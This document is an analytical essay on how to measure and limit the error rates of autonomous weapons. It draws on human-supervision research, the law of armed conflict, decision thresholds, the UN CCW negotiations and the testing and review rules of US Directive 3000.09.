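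That 95% is an average over all objects, so it is weak protection where targets are rare. Among 20,000 vehicles on the public road, the sets could be wrong for 1,000, and the guarantee would still hold if all 1,000 were civilian vehicles labelled only "military". If the weapon attacked those 1,000 and all 100 real military vehicles, its precision would be 9%. A commander therefore needs a guarantee calibrated separately on civilian vehicles, as in the simple version.

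The 1 in 4,000 is also an average, taken over all the samples testers might have drawn. For any one sample of 3,999 vehicles, there is a 37% chance that the weapon's true rate is higher than that, and a 5% chance that it is more than three times as high. This is why it took about 12,000 vehicles to demonstrate the rate with 95% confidence. The method also doesn't guarantee that the weapon will find any targets, because military vehicles may rarely score above the cut-off.

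All of this depends on an assumption called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration objects together with the new ones would not change the probabilities. Snow or a new type of lorry violates this assumption, and an enemy who builds decoys violates it deliberately.

### A second check

A human supervisor can in principle catch errors that the software makes with full confidence, but supervision helps less if the supervisor makes the same errors.

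Cazares shows how a second machine can improve precision. In her hypothetical example, a cargo scanner raises 590 alarms, of which only 90 are real, for a precision of 0.15. She adds a more complex and expensive scanner that examines only those 590 items. It raises an alarm on 88 of the 90 threats and 20 of the 500 harmless items, which increases precision to 0.81. Detection probability falls only from 0.90 to 0.88. The second scan is easier because the first has already raised the share of threats from 1% to 15%.

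Her second scanner wrongly confirms 4% of the first one's false alarms. The next table changes only that percentage and keeps the second scanner's detection of threats the same.

| Share of the first scanner's false alarms that the second confirms | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 20 | 81% |
| 20% | 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 250 | 26% |
| 100% | 500 | 15% |

If the second check repeats all of the first one's mistakes, it doesn't improve precision and only causes two more threats to be missed. A supervisor's accuracy on randomly chosen vehicles is therefore a poor guide to how many mistaken attacks the supervisor will cancel. Testers have to measure the supervisor's accuracy on the vehicles that the weapon mistook for threats.

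An operator who sees only the weapon's blurred video is likely to mistake some of the same tractors for tanks. An operator who also has a second drone's view or a report from troops nearby has a better chance of catching the error. The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 had little independent information of this sort.

### Do supervisors follow wrong advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. Evidence from military subjects is scarce. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 members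 of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to include trials in which the AI's advice was right. The rate for trials with wrong advice is closer to what a commander needs to know. Kahn and colleagues estimate it at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and AI background.

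The public also had more reason than the cadets to follow advice. In practice rounds without a time limit, they were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets were right 77% of the time. The gap in automation bias remained after adjusting for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, about the same rate as the public. That figure is doubtful because it covers 516 trials, almost exactly the number of easier trials in which cadets would have received any AI advice, including advice they already agreed with. If cadets who were right from the start and kept their answers were counted as rejecting the advice, the 44% greatly overstates distrust.

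Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source of advice as extensively tested. This is sensible if the tests match the situation, but otherwise good test results will make a supervisor less likely to catch the errors.

The cadets probably had an easier task than someone supervising a weapon would. They gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while a supervisor may see the weapon's label first. Kahn and colleagues cite research that independent checking is one of the best protections against automation bias. The cadets also faced no danger, fatigue or long wait. The experiment did not measure whether people fail to act when a machine raises no alarm.

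More accurate software may also make people less careful. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a weapon selects a wrong object 2% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of these errors, so 0.4% of its selections are uncaught errors. If an upgrade halves the weapon's error rate to 1% but the supervisor then catches only half of the errors, that figure rises to 0.5%. Unreliable software can make people trust it too little, as when somebody on the American warship off Bahrain silenced its radar alarm.

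### Expecting a target

Supervisors' expectations also affect their mistakes. In *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, Silk (1995) analysed US Army tests in which people searched infrared or simulated infrared images for military vehicles. Most images in one series contained three to seven vehicles, while about 85% of those in another contained exactly one. Observers in the first series raised about 20 times as many false alarms, which Silk attributes mainly to their expecting several targets in each image. The comparison is imperfect because the first series showed a scale model and the second real terrain.

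The second series provides cleaner evidence. For each of ten backgrounds, the testers made six versions of the image, changing only the vehicle so that it looked less like a military one. The more often observers missed the vehicle, the more false alarms they raised elsewhere in the image. Because the clutter was identical, Silk concludes that people who had not found the target they expected were more willing to mark something else. In these tests, expectation affected false alarms much more than clutter did, but it had far less effect on how many real targets people found.

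A supervisor who has heard that a tank column is nearby may likewise be more willing to confirm an ambiguous vehicle as a target when it is really a tractor. Supervisors will also differ from each other. Silk found that observers varied much more in how readily they declared a target than in how well they could tell targets from background. Some people's "100% confident" answers were about as reliable as other people's "0% confident" ones. Two equally skilled operators could therefore cancel very different numbers of attacks, though Silk suggests that training or feedback might reduce the difference.

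### Seconds to intervene

Even a supervisor with good judgment can't stop a mistaken attack if the decision comes too late. Suppose a munition reports an object 20 seconds before impact, the radio link takes one second, and the munition can't turn away in its last three seconds. That leaves the supervisor 16 seconds, enough to judge two objects at eight seconds each. If ten munitions report objects at the same moment, eight attacks go ahead unexamined.

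ARI, an American advocacy group, argued in 2026 that supervisors under this kind of pressure end up approving the system's decisions without properly checking them. It wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exemptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders. Five seconds may be too short for a difficult image. The West Point cadets misidentified nearly a quarter of the aircraft in untimed practice, although experienced operators might do better.

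Slow missions are also hard to supervise because, as Devitt notes, people lose attention when a system does nothing of interest for long periods. She proposes simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, so that people can examine a weapon's behaviour at a pace they can follow. These simulations would help a commander decide whether to launch, but they wouldn't give the supervisor more time during the attack.

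### Testing the operator and the weapon together

Separate performance figures for the weapon and its operator can't simply be combined, because operators change their behaviour in response to the machine. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, recommend judging the human and the machine as a single system, with qualified operators and regular recertification of units. They write about decision-support software, but the reasoning applies to a supervised weapon. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, argue that representative users must join testing much earlier and more often than usual. They cite early autopilots, which engineers could easily build to hold a course and altitude. It was much harder to work out how pilots and autopilots should share control without occasionally crashing.

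A joint test should measure the share of the machine's errors that the supervisor catches, the share of correct attacks that they wrongly stop, and the time they need to intervene. The table applies these measures to the invented classifier on the public road, assuming that the weapon attacks everything the classifier reports unless a supervisor cancels the attack.

| Supervisor | Civilian vehicles attacked | Military vehicles attacked | Precision |
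|---|---|---|---|
| None | 398 | 95 | 19% |
| Catches 90% of errors, wrongly stops 10% of correct attacks | 40 | 86 | 68% |
| Same judgment, but in time for only half of the attacks | 219 | 90 | 29% |

If the supervisor still stopped 10% of the correct attacks, they would have to catch about 99% of the errors to reach 95% precision. Delay is so harmful here because the weapon attacks unless someone objects. If it needed approval for each attack, late answers would lead to missed targets instead of civilian deaths, but it would no longer be autonomous.

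To measure the share of errors that operators catch, testers need errors, and a good weapon makes few. Testers can stage some by using objects that the software has already misidentified. If operators catch all of 59 staged errors, the share they miss could still be as high as 5% at 95% confidence, and higher if only two or three operators took part. The test will also overstate how many errors operators catch in normal use if the staged errors come too often, because people who see a mistake every ten minutes will look for the next one and may be more alert than a supervisor whose weapon has been right for a month.

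## How low must the error rate be, and compared with what?

The software and the supervisor won't prevent every mistaken attack, so an army has to decide how many it will accept. The law of armed conflict sets duties for attackers but no maximum error rate. Lawyers, soldiers and governments disagree about whether anyone should set one, and about what a weapon's error rate should be compared with.

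### What the law requires of an attacker

Attackers have the same basic duties whatever weapon they use. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) summarises these as distinguishing civilians from combatants, avoiding disproportionate civilian harm and taking feasible precautions. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) gives the details.

- Distinction. Attackers may aim only at combatants, at civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and at military objectives such as a tank or an ammunition store.
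- Proportionality. They may not attack if they expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

In cases of doubt, the Protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object has no military use. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, consider most of its rules on attacks binding on every state as customary law.

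None of these rules contains a percentage, and a single error rate couldn't cover them all. Precision, the share of attacked objects that are real targets, is relevant to distinction. Proportionality concerns the people near a real target, so using a weapon with perfect precision can still be unlawful, for example if it hits a tank beside a crowded bus.

The rule on doubt is also hard to apply to an autonomous weapon. It applies to a particular object, such as a van, which a soldier can look at again, but a commander deciding before launch has only an error rate for vans in general.

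### Reasonable certainty

Armies usually express the standard in words. The rules of engagement for American troops invading Iraq in 2003 required "positive identification", defined as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. International judges applied a similar test that year in the case of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who commanded the siege of Sarajevo. They considered whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, from the information available at the time, that the person attacked was a combatant.

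Under such a test, the outcome doesn't settle whether an attack was lawful. An attack that kills a civilian can be an honest and reasonable mistake, and a careless attack can breach the duty to take precautions even if it happens to hit a tank. The share of attacks that hit the wrong object therefore doesn't measure how many were unlawful.

Governments differ on how much doubt rules out an attack. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on doubt applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The US Department of Defense's legal manual rejected a presumption of civilian status until a 2023 revision. Both extremes can be excluded. If any doubt ruled out an attack, nobody could ever attack, and if a bare majority of the evidence were enough, up to 49 attacks in 100 could hit civilians.

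Scholars disagree about how much certainty to require between these extremes. In 2012 the American military lawyer Geoffrey Corn looked to the law on police searches, in which judges apply graded standards such as "probable cause" without assigning them percentages. Others would let the required certainty vary with what is at stake.

People who want a percentage can point out that those who agree on a wording may still disagree about what it means. Silk's observers, for example, meant very different things by "100% confident". Testers can also check a system's performance against a number.

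The same level of confidence can rest on different evidence. A commander might be 95% sure because of one informant, or because three independent sensors agree. In the first case, if a second source is easy to find, the duty to take precautions would require the commander to look for it. Attackers could also treat a fixed percentage as permission to attack, because once they reach it they have less reason to keep checking.

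Armies can leave the percentage unspecified for soldiers, but somebody has to set an autonomous weapon's decision threshold. An engineer will choose the number if lawyers decline to discuss it.

### As good as the people it replaces

One answer is that the weapon need only do as well as the people who would otherwise carry out the attack. People make terrible mistakes. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* recounts an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The aid worker had loaded his car with water jugs, which the US military reportedly mistook for explosives. If a machine made fewer such mistakes, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths.

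The roboticist Ronald Arkin, the best-known advocate of this view, argues that a robot doesn't have to shoot first to protect itself and feels no fear or anger, so it might one day obey the law better than soldiers do, even if imperfectly. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a ban could mean giving up weapons that would harm civilians less than non-autonomous ones. Russia claimed similar benefits at a preparatory meeting, according to a machine transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). These arguments are about what could happen, and in 2013 Schmitt and Thurnher themselves wrote that no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage.

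The argument has three premises: the law tolerates reasonable human mistakes, being killed by a machine's mistake is no worse for a civilian than being killed by a person's, and both error rates are measurable. Critics dispute the second on moral grounds, but the most pressing problem in practice is measuring the error rates.

There seem to be no public figures for how often soldiers attack the wrong object in combat. The nearest figures come from the soldiers compared with Maven, who were only identifying tanks, and the West Point cadets, who were only classifying aircraft in an experiment. Combat records can't replace these missing figures, because armies that don't know what a weapon hit often don't know what their soldiers hit either.

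The comparison also depends on which people the weapon is compared with. A drone crew with an hour of video and a legal adviser will make different mistakes from a frightened 19-year-old at a checkpoint, and the same weapon could be better than one and worse than the other. Sometimes neither is available. Schmitt and Thurnher expect armies to abandon human control partly because jamming can cut the link to an operator and future combat may be too fast for people to follow. They also cite an estimate that one Predator drone needs at least 55 people to operate it. A mediocre autonomous weapon may spare civilians if the alternative is unguided artillery, but if the commander could wait a day instead, the weapon has to be compared with an option that attacks nobody by mistake.

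A fair test would show soldiers and the weapon the same scenes, give each the information and time it would have in combat, and count the non-targets each selected for attack. The test would have to be large. If soldiers selected 2% of non-targets and the weapon 1%, testers would need to show each about 2,300 non-targets to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

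Even a much lower error rate might not reduce civilian deaths. If a weapon makes half as many mistakes per attack as soldiers do, but its low cost leads the army to attack three times as often, the total number of mistakes rises by half.

Lawyers can also object that the law requires every feasible precaution, not just matching the average soldier. If an army could halve the weapon's errors by having a person check its choices, it can't defend skipping the check by saying that soldiers alone would have done no better. Supporters can reply that the same duty may sometimes require using the weapon, when it is the most accurate option available. Both points seem right. There is little reason to use a weapon that performs worse than the realistic alternative, but performing better doesn't establish that an attack is lawful.

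### Foreseeing and limiting the effects

In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC defends a prohibition on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. This standard depends on what the commander can foresee and control rather than on the weapon's average performance. The ICRC considers the prohibition an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks, and wants testing in realistic and variable environments to support it.

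An average may not satisfy this requirement. In an invented example, two weapons each attack a false target in one mission out of 100. The first has the same 1% risk everywhere. The second makes mistakes only when a market fills the area with delivery vans, which happens in one mission out of 50, and then it attacks a van half the time. A commander who knows about the vans can prevent all of the second weapon's mistakes by keeping it away on market days, but one who has seen only the average may send it into the market.

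An artillery officer might object that nobody can foresee exactly what any weapon will do, and that commanders lawfully fire shells knowing only the spread within which they will land. But that spread surrounds a place that somebody chose and could examine, whereas a searching munition finds the place to strike itself. This reply is convincing for a munition that searches farmland for an hour, but much weaker for one that searches a small, recently observed area for two minutes, where the commander may know more about the likely effects than the artillery officer does.

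The ICRC also identifies a kind of mistake that accuracy scores miss. Some objects, such as tanks, warships and military radars, are military by nature. Others, such as a civilian bus carrying troops, are military only because of how they are being used. If the army returns the bus to its owner before the weapon strikes, the classifier could identify the bus correctly and the attack would still be on civilians. The ICRC therefore wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also wants them to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, because it doubts that a weapon could reliably spare the wounded and those who are surrendering.

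This approach fails to define how much foresight is enough. The ICRC's own paper calls for targeting functions to be "adequately predictable and reliable", but a tester would still need to know what rate is adequate.

### Judgments without a right answer

A third group of critics thinks no error rate could be low enough for some legal judgments. Human Rights Watch wrote in a 2012 report that fully autonomous weapons would be "unable to meet legal standards". Schmitt and Thurnher wrote their article partly to rebut that report. Anews reports that the UN human rights office has questioned whether machines can make the complex assessments the law requires. Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, warns that numbers can displace the qualitative judgment expected of a commander.

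Proportionality is the clearest case of a judgment whose error rate can't be measured. To measure a classifier's accuracy, testers need to know the correct label for every object. They can establish that a vehicle was a tank, but not whether ten civilian deaths would have been excessive for destroying a particular bridge. That depends on how much the bridge matters to the campaign, what other routes exist and whether the attack could wait until night. If two experienced commanders disagree, testers have no correct label to score the machine against.

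An error rate can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. In November 2023 an Israeli missile in southern Lebanon killed a grandmother and three granddaughters whose family had just loaded water jugs into a car, much as the aid worker in Kabul had. Just Security suggests that software trained to spot car bombs may have flagged both cars, but acknowledges that it is impossible to know how they were selected as targets. Such software could score well at recognising people loading containers, but the score would not show what the containers held.

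An army that dismisses error rates as legally meaningless could approve a munition that attacks one tractor in three. Commanders can make the proportionality judgment themselves before launch by choosing an area without civilians, so that the weapon only has to recognise vehicles. Critics can reply that this judgment no longer holds once a family drives into the area, and that the weapon cannot reassess proportionality. So a poor error rate can be reason enough to reject a weapon, but even with a good one, the commander still has to judge whether an attack is proportionate and how long that judgment will hold.

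### Weighing unequal errors

Decision theory offers a way to turn the costs of each mistake into a required level of certainty. Let B be the benefit of attacking a valid target, C the harm of attacking something else, and p the probability that the object is a valid target. An attack is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

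| Harm of a wrongful attack, relative to the benefit of a rightful one | Certainty needed |
|---|---|
| A quarter as great | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as great | 90% |
| 99 times as great | 99% |
| 999 times as great | 99.9% |

The invented classifier had a precision of 99.5% against the military column, high enough for the 99% row. On the public road its precision was about 19%, too low for any row. To reach 99% on the road without missing more military vehicles, it would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 21,000. Testers would have to show it about 62,000 civilian vehicles without a false positive to demonstrate that rate at 95% confidence.

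The rule applies to each object rather than to the average. Suppose a weapon makes 1,000 attacks, 970 at 99.9% certainty and 30 at 70%. It would make about ten mistakes, so its overall precision would be 99%. But the 30 attacks at 70% would be far below the 99% threshold and would cause nine of the ten mistakes.

Many lawyers reject this whole approach because, as the first row of the table shows, the formula permits an attack on someone who is 80% likely to be a civilian if the target is valuable enough. The rule on doubt makes no exception for valuable targets. Lawyers also object that there is no common unit for a civilian's life and a destroyed tank, so whoever picks the ratio can pick it to produce the answer they want. And the formula compares attacking with doing nothing, whereas the duty to take precautions may require the commander to wait for a better view even when p is above the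 bar.

The simple version also leaves out bystanders near a valid target. If every attack carries an expected harm H to them, whether or not the target is valid, the condition becomes p > (C + H) / (B + C). With C at 99 times B and H at half of B, the required probability rises from 99% to 99.5%. If H exceeds B, p would have to exceed 1, so no amount of certainty justifies the attack. Proportionality has a similar effect, but the legal limit is "excessive" harm, and lawyers don't agree that this means any harm greater than the benefit.

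The formula still shows what a chosen threshold implies. A commander who would attack any object at 90% certainty is treating a wrongful attack as at most nine times as bad as a rightful one is good. If that commander thinks destroying a school bus is a thousand times worse than missing a truck, the threshold is too low by the commander's own values. The formula also shows why one threshold can't suit every task, since the harm from not firing varies. If a ship's gun fails to fire at an incoming missile, the ship may be lost, but a munition that passes over a parked truck can often find it again the next day.

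### Pass-or-fail tests for protected emblems

Some mistakes are so serious that an army might prefer a flat prohibition to an acceptable error rate. A 2026 Just Security article proposes such a prohibition for the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions. Intentionally attacking those people or objects is a war crime. According to the article, the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers or other humanitarian actors, and the emblems appear to be missing from training data or treated as background.

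Under the proposal, the Pentagon's director of operational testing would test, pass or fail, whether an algorithm refrains from recommending a strike when an emblem is present. Commanders would have to confirm before deployment that the system accounts for local humanitarian organisations and civilian conditions. The ICRC would convene a working group on training data and standards. The article is mainly about software that recommends targets to people, but an autonomous weapon needs the pass-or-fail test more, because no one reviews its choice of target.

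A pass-or-fail test is still subject to statistical uncertainty. A weapon that wrongly attacks 1% of marked ambulances could still spare 299 in a row. Testers would also need to include unmarked trucks of a type the weapon is supposed to attack, because a weapon that never fired would pass without recognising a single emblem.

The sensor also limits what a weapon can recognize. Radar doesn't show a painted cross, and an infrared camera may not either. In April 2024 Israeli forces struck a marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza at night, and the Israeli army said afterwards that its drone's camera could not make out the logos in the dark. A weapon that can't see emblems should fail a test of recognizing them, however good its software is.

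That convoy carried the charity's own logo, which is different from the three treaty emblems. According to Just Security, algorithms would have to deal with many such logos, and aid workers otherwise look much like soldiers. They travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, work from guarded compounds, use radios heavily and stay in contact with armed groups.

The article accepts the risk that an enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition truck, or that someone could poison the training data, but argues that an enemy's crime doesn't cancel the duty to protect civilians. The law supports a cautious setting, because medical vehicles that an enemy misuses generally lose their protection only after a warning, which a munition has no practical way to give. An army whose munitions spared everything with an emblem would therefore lose some targets, but few that it could lawfully have attacked without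 a person's involvement.

Most civilians carry no emblem, so a perfect score on emblem recognition would not have helped the family in Lebanon. It could even do harm if a commander took the absence of an emblem as evidence that a vehicle is military.

### What states agreed at the United Nations

A December 2025 draft by the expert group of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW GGE on LAWS) would have prohibited weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. It also called for states to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and to test weapons with realistic simulations. The draft gave no figure for any of these requirements and set no minimum level of reliability.

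By July 2026 the draft required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript, delegations argued over those words in the last week of talks. Australia and Singapore wanted to add a qualifier such as "adequately" or "sufficiently". Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard the text required. Britain said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. Ukraine wanted to keep predictability and reliability because any responsible user would want both.

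The qualifier would make the text achievable, because "reliable" alone could mean that the weapon never fails, a standard no weapon meets. But it would also let each state decide for itself what was adequate.

On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms and added an explanation of them, but acknowledged that some delegations did not consider them agreed in humanitarian law, according to a second United Nations transcript. States adopted the report the next day without the references to predictability and reliability, as Human Rights Watch noted. According to the chair's later summary, the adopted text requires that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

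The text also has limited legal force. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the text was adopted that the agreed elements create no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgment set no standards beyond existing law. Türkiye has not joined the First Additional Protocol and opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

The review conference in November 2026 ended without a binding agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding instrument, and about 100 supported binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention works by consensus among 128 parties, so a single objection can block a decision. Some formal sessions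 had already been cancelled because of Russian objections over procedure, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the conference.

Under its new two-year mandate, the expert group is to recommend whether any instrument should be binding. Anews reported that the ICRC wants one that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Unless the experts also define "unpredictable", a commander in 2028 will still have to decide which error rate is low enough.

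## How do test results become limits on use?

Suppose an army will accept at most one false attack in 100 missions. Its testers must then work out where the weapon meets that standard and how long it can search while still meeting it. A test supports use only in the operating conditions it covered, so the permission should name those conditions and exclude others. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest published text of Directive 3000.09, similarly requires commanders to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing and certification.

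### One test sheet, three answers

The invented test sheet below is for a munition that searches for tanks and attacks them. Each trial is a pass over a different civilian vehicle or other object that resembles a tank, and an error is a pass on which the munition tried to attack. The fourth column gives the range of true error rates compatible with the results, with each end at 95% confidence. The sixth column applies the mission formula to a search of one square kilometre with no real target in it.

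| Condition | Trials | Errors | Possible error rate | Confusable objects per km² | Chance of a false attack in 1 km² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open desert | 3,000 | 0 | 0% to 0.1% | 0.5 | 0% to 0.05% |
| Farmland | 1,000 | 20 | 1.3% to 2.9% | 5 | 6% to 13% |
| Town | 20 | 0 | 0% to 14% | 50 | 0% to 99.9% |

The sheet supports a use if even the highest possible error rate would meet the army's standard of 1% per mission, as it easily does in the desert. The sheet forbids a use if even the lowest possible rate would exceed that standard, as it does in farmland, where searching a single square kilometre carries a risk of at least 6%. The sheet lists use in the town as unknown because the risk there could be anywhere from zero to near certainty.

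Although the munition made no errors in either the desert or the town, only the desert had enough test passes to justify approval. The munition may be excellent in towns, but testers would need about 15,000 passes without an error to support a search of one square kilometre there. More passes over farmland would waste time, because the munition has already failed there and needs better software.

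The munition's performance is also unknown in any conditions missing from the sheet. If all 3,000 desert passes took place by day, in clear weather and without decoys, the sheet doesn't support a desert mission at night. The sheet also doesn't show how often the munition detects real targets, and a munition that never attacked anything would have a perfect record on it. The commander therefore needs the detection probability in the same conditions to judge whether a desert mission is worth flying.

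### Writing the limits into an order

The area limit follows from the sheet. With an error rate of up to 0.1% and one confusable object every two square kilometres, the munition can search 20 square kilometres of desert before the risk of a false attack reaches 1%. At five square kilometres a minute, that takes four minutes.

Both limits depend on how many confusable objects are present. The sheet in effect allows the munition to encounter about ten of them. If a convoy of lorries arrives and raises the density to two per square kilometre, the permitted area shrinks to five square kilometres. An order should therefore also state how recent the reconnaissance must be.

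The target class has to be the one used in the test. A munition that searches for radar lorries instead of tanks will probably confuse them with other lorries, and the sheet for tanks doesn't include the rate of that error.

The number of weapons matters because the 1% risk of a false attack applies to each one. If ten munitions each search their own 20 square kilometres and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one false attack is about 10%. To keep the risk for the whole operation within 1%, the commander would have to limit the ten munitions to a combined search area of 20 square kilometres. A cap on how many fly at once also limits the damage from a flaw they share.

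Supervision can justify looser limits only if testers have measured how many of the munition's errors supervisors catch. If joint tests established that they catch at least 90%, the permitted area in farmland would rise from 0.07 to 0.7 square kilometres, which is still too small to be useful. If a supervisor cancelled some attacks during the desert trials, the zero errors recorded there are a result for the munition and supervisor together, so the order has to require a supervisor and a working radio link.

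The weapon must also be able to keep to the limits. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that complete engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for input. Time is probably the safer limit, because jamming can make a munition misjudge its position but doesn't stop its clock.

### When to stop

The sheet is a prediction, and use in the field can prove it wrong. Suppose the tests promised one false attack in 100 missions, and the munition makes three in its first 50. A weapon that kept the promise would do that badly only about 1.4% of the time, so the army should stop using it. (The 1.4% is not the probability that the weapon is sound, which would also depend on how strong the earlier evidence was.)

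A stopping rule sets in advance how many false attacks will halt use of the system, so that nobody can explain them away one at a time. The table shows how rules of different strictness would perform over 50 missions.

| Stop at | True rate 1%, as promised | True rate 5% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false attack | 39% chance of stopping | 92% | 99.5% |
| Second false attack | 9% | 72% | 97% |
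| Third false attack | 1.4% | 46% | 89% |

If an army stops using a weapon only after its third false attack, it will almost never stop one that performs as promised, but more than half the time it will miss one that is five times worse. It must also wait for three wrongful attacks, each of which may have killed people. Stopping at the first false attack would catch the worse weapon much more often, but would also often halt one that performs as promised. The right choice depends on how much harm stopping would do. Most campaigns can absorb a two-day pause to study recordings, but withdrawing a base's only defence against drones would leave it exposed. An army could pause at the first false attack and withdraw the weapon at the third.

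Each condition also needs its own count, because three errors at dusk could otherwise go unnoticed among 200 daytime missions without an error. If all three false attacks happen in one operation, the 1.4% no longer applies, since the errors may have a single cause. A shared cause would be a stronger reason to stop, because every other copy of the weapon may have the same flaw.

### If nobody knows who was hit

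All of this assumes the army learns about false attacks, but battle damage assessment often misses them. Suppose investigators discover only one false attack in five. A weapon that makes a false attack on one mission in ten will then appear to make one on only one mission in 50. The rule of stopping at the third false attack would catch this weapon 8% of the time instead of 89%.

The army can correct part of this by counting only the attacks in which somebody identified the object. Three false attacks among 20 identified ones would have a chance of about 0.1% if the promised rate were true, which makes them much stronger evidence against that rate than three among 50 missions. But the identified attacks have to resemble the rest, as they would if the army filmed a random one in five, but not if it filmed only those near a main road.

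Recorded sensor data can replace some of the missing evidence. A munition that transmits images until impact leaves a record even though it destroys its camera. But jamming can block the transmission, and an analyst may misidentify a blurred tractor just as the software did. Even on test ranges, testers need equipment to establish what happened. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, asks in *Test and Evaluation Resources* for investment in collecting data from several sources so that testers can reconstruct events accurately.

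The army can run the software on a surveillance drone, without firing, to monitor a weapon already in use as well as to test a new one. If the error rate in testing was one per 1,000 confusable objects, and the drone passes 200 of these a day, the army should expect two errors in ten days. Seven or more errors in that time would occur less than 0.5% of the time at the tested rate, but 87% of the time if the true rate were five times higher. The 50-mission rule had only a 46% chance of catching a fivefold increase. The drone may fly higher than the munition or see objects from a different angle, which would make the comparison less reliable.

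Analysts can't examine every recording, but they can review a random sample. The sample should include objects the software passed over, because those show how many targets it misses. The analysts should not be the people who chose the targets, and they should judge each object before seeing the software's label.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The American directive contains most of these elements but no numbers. It requires realistic developmental and operational tests of autonomous weapons against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, however the military buys them. After the first operational tests, the service must collect data and check that later software changes haven't weakened safety features. Tests must also show that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

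Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Before fielding, the officials verify that testers have assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that someone will monitor changes in the environment, the data inputs and the weapon's use.

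A substantial change in the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures requires a new review if it takes the weapon outside the earlier approval. Whether an army needed a new review to move the munition on the test sheet from desert to farmland would therefore depend on how narrowly officials had written the approval. An approval for "open terrain" might cover both.

Weapons exempt from the senior review include those that work only semi-autonomously, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones against objects rather than people. A particular tank formation that an operator has selected counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of this model" doesn't. Two munitions with the same software and error rate could therefore differ in whether they need the review. The deputy secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent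 military need.

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering must oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives neither a threshold nor the number of false attacks at which use must stop.

Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has still said little about which weapons have been reviewed.

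Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, whereas the American directive covers autonomy in weapons whether or not they use AI. The American directive therefore covers a missile that homes in on radar signals by a simple fixed rule, but JSP 936 does not. JSP 936 also covers AI software that only recommends targets to people, which the American directive covers only as part of a weapon system.

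### Has anyone rewritten it?

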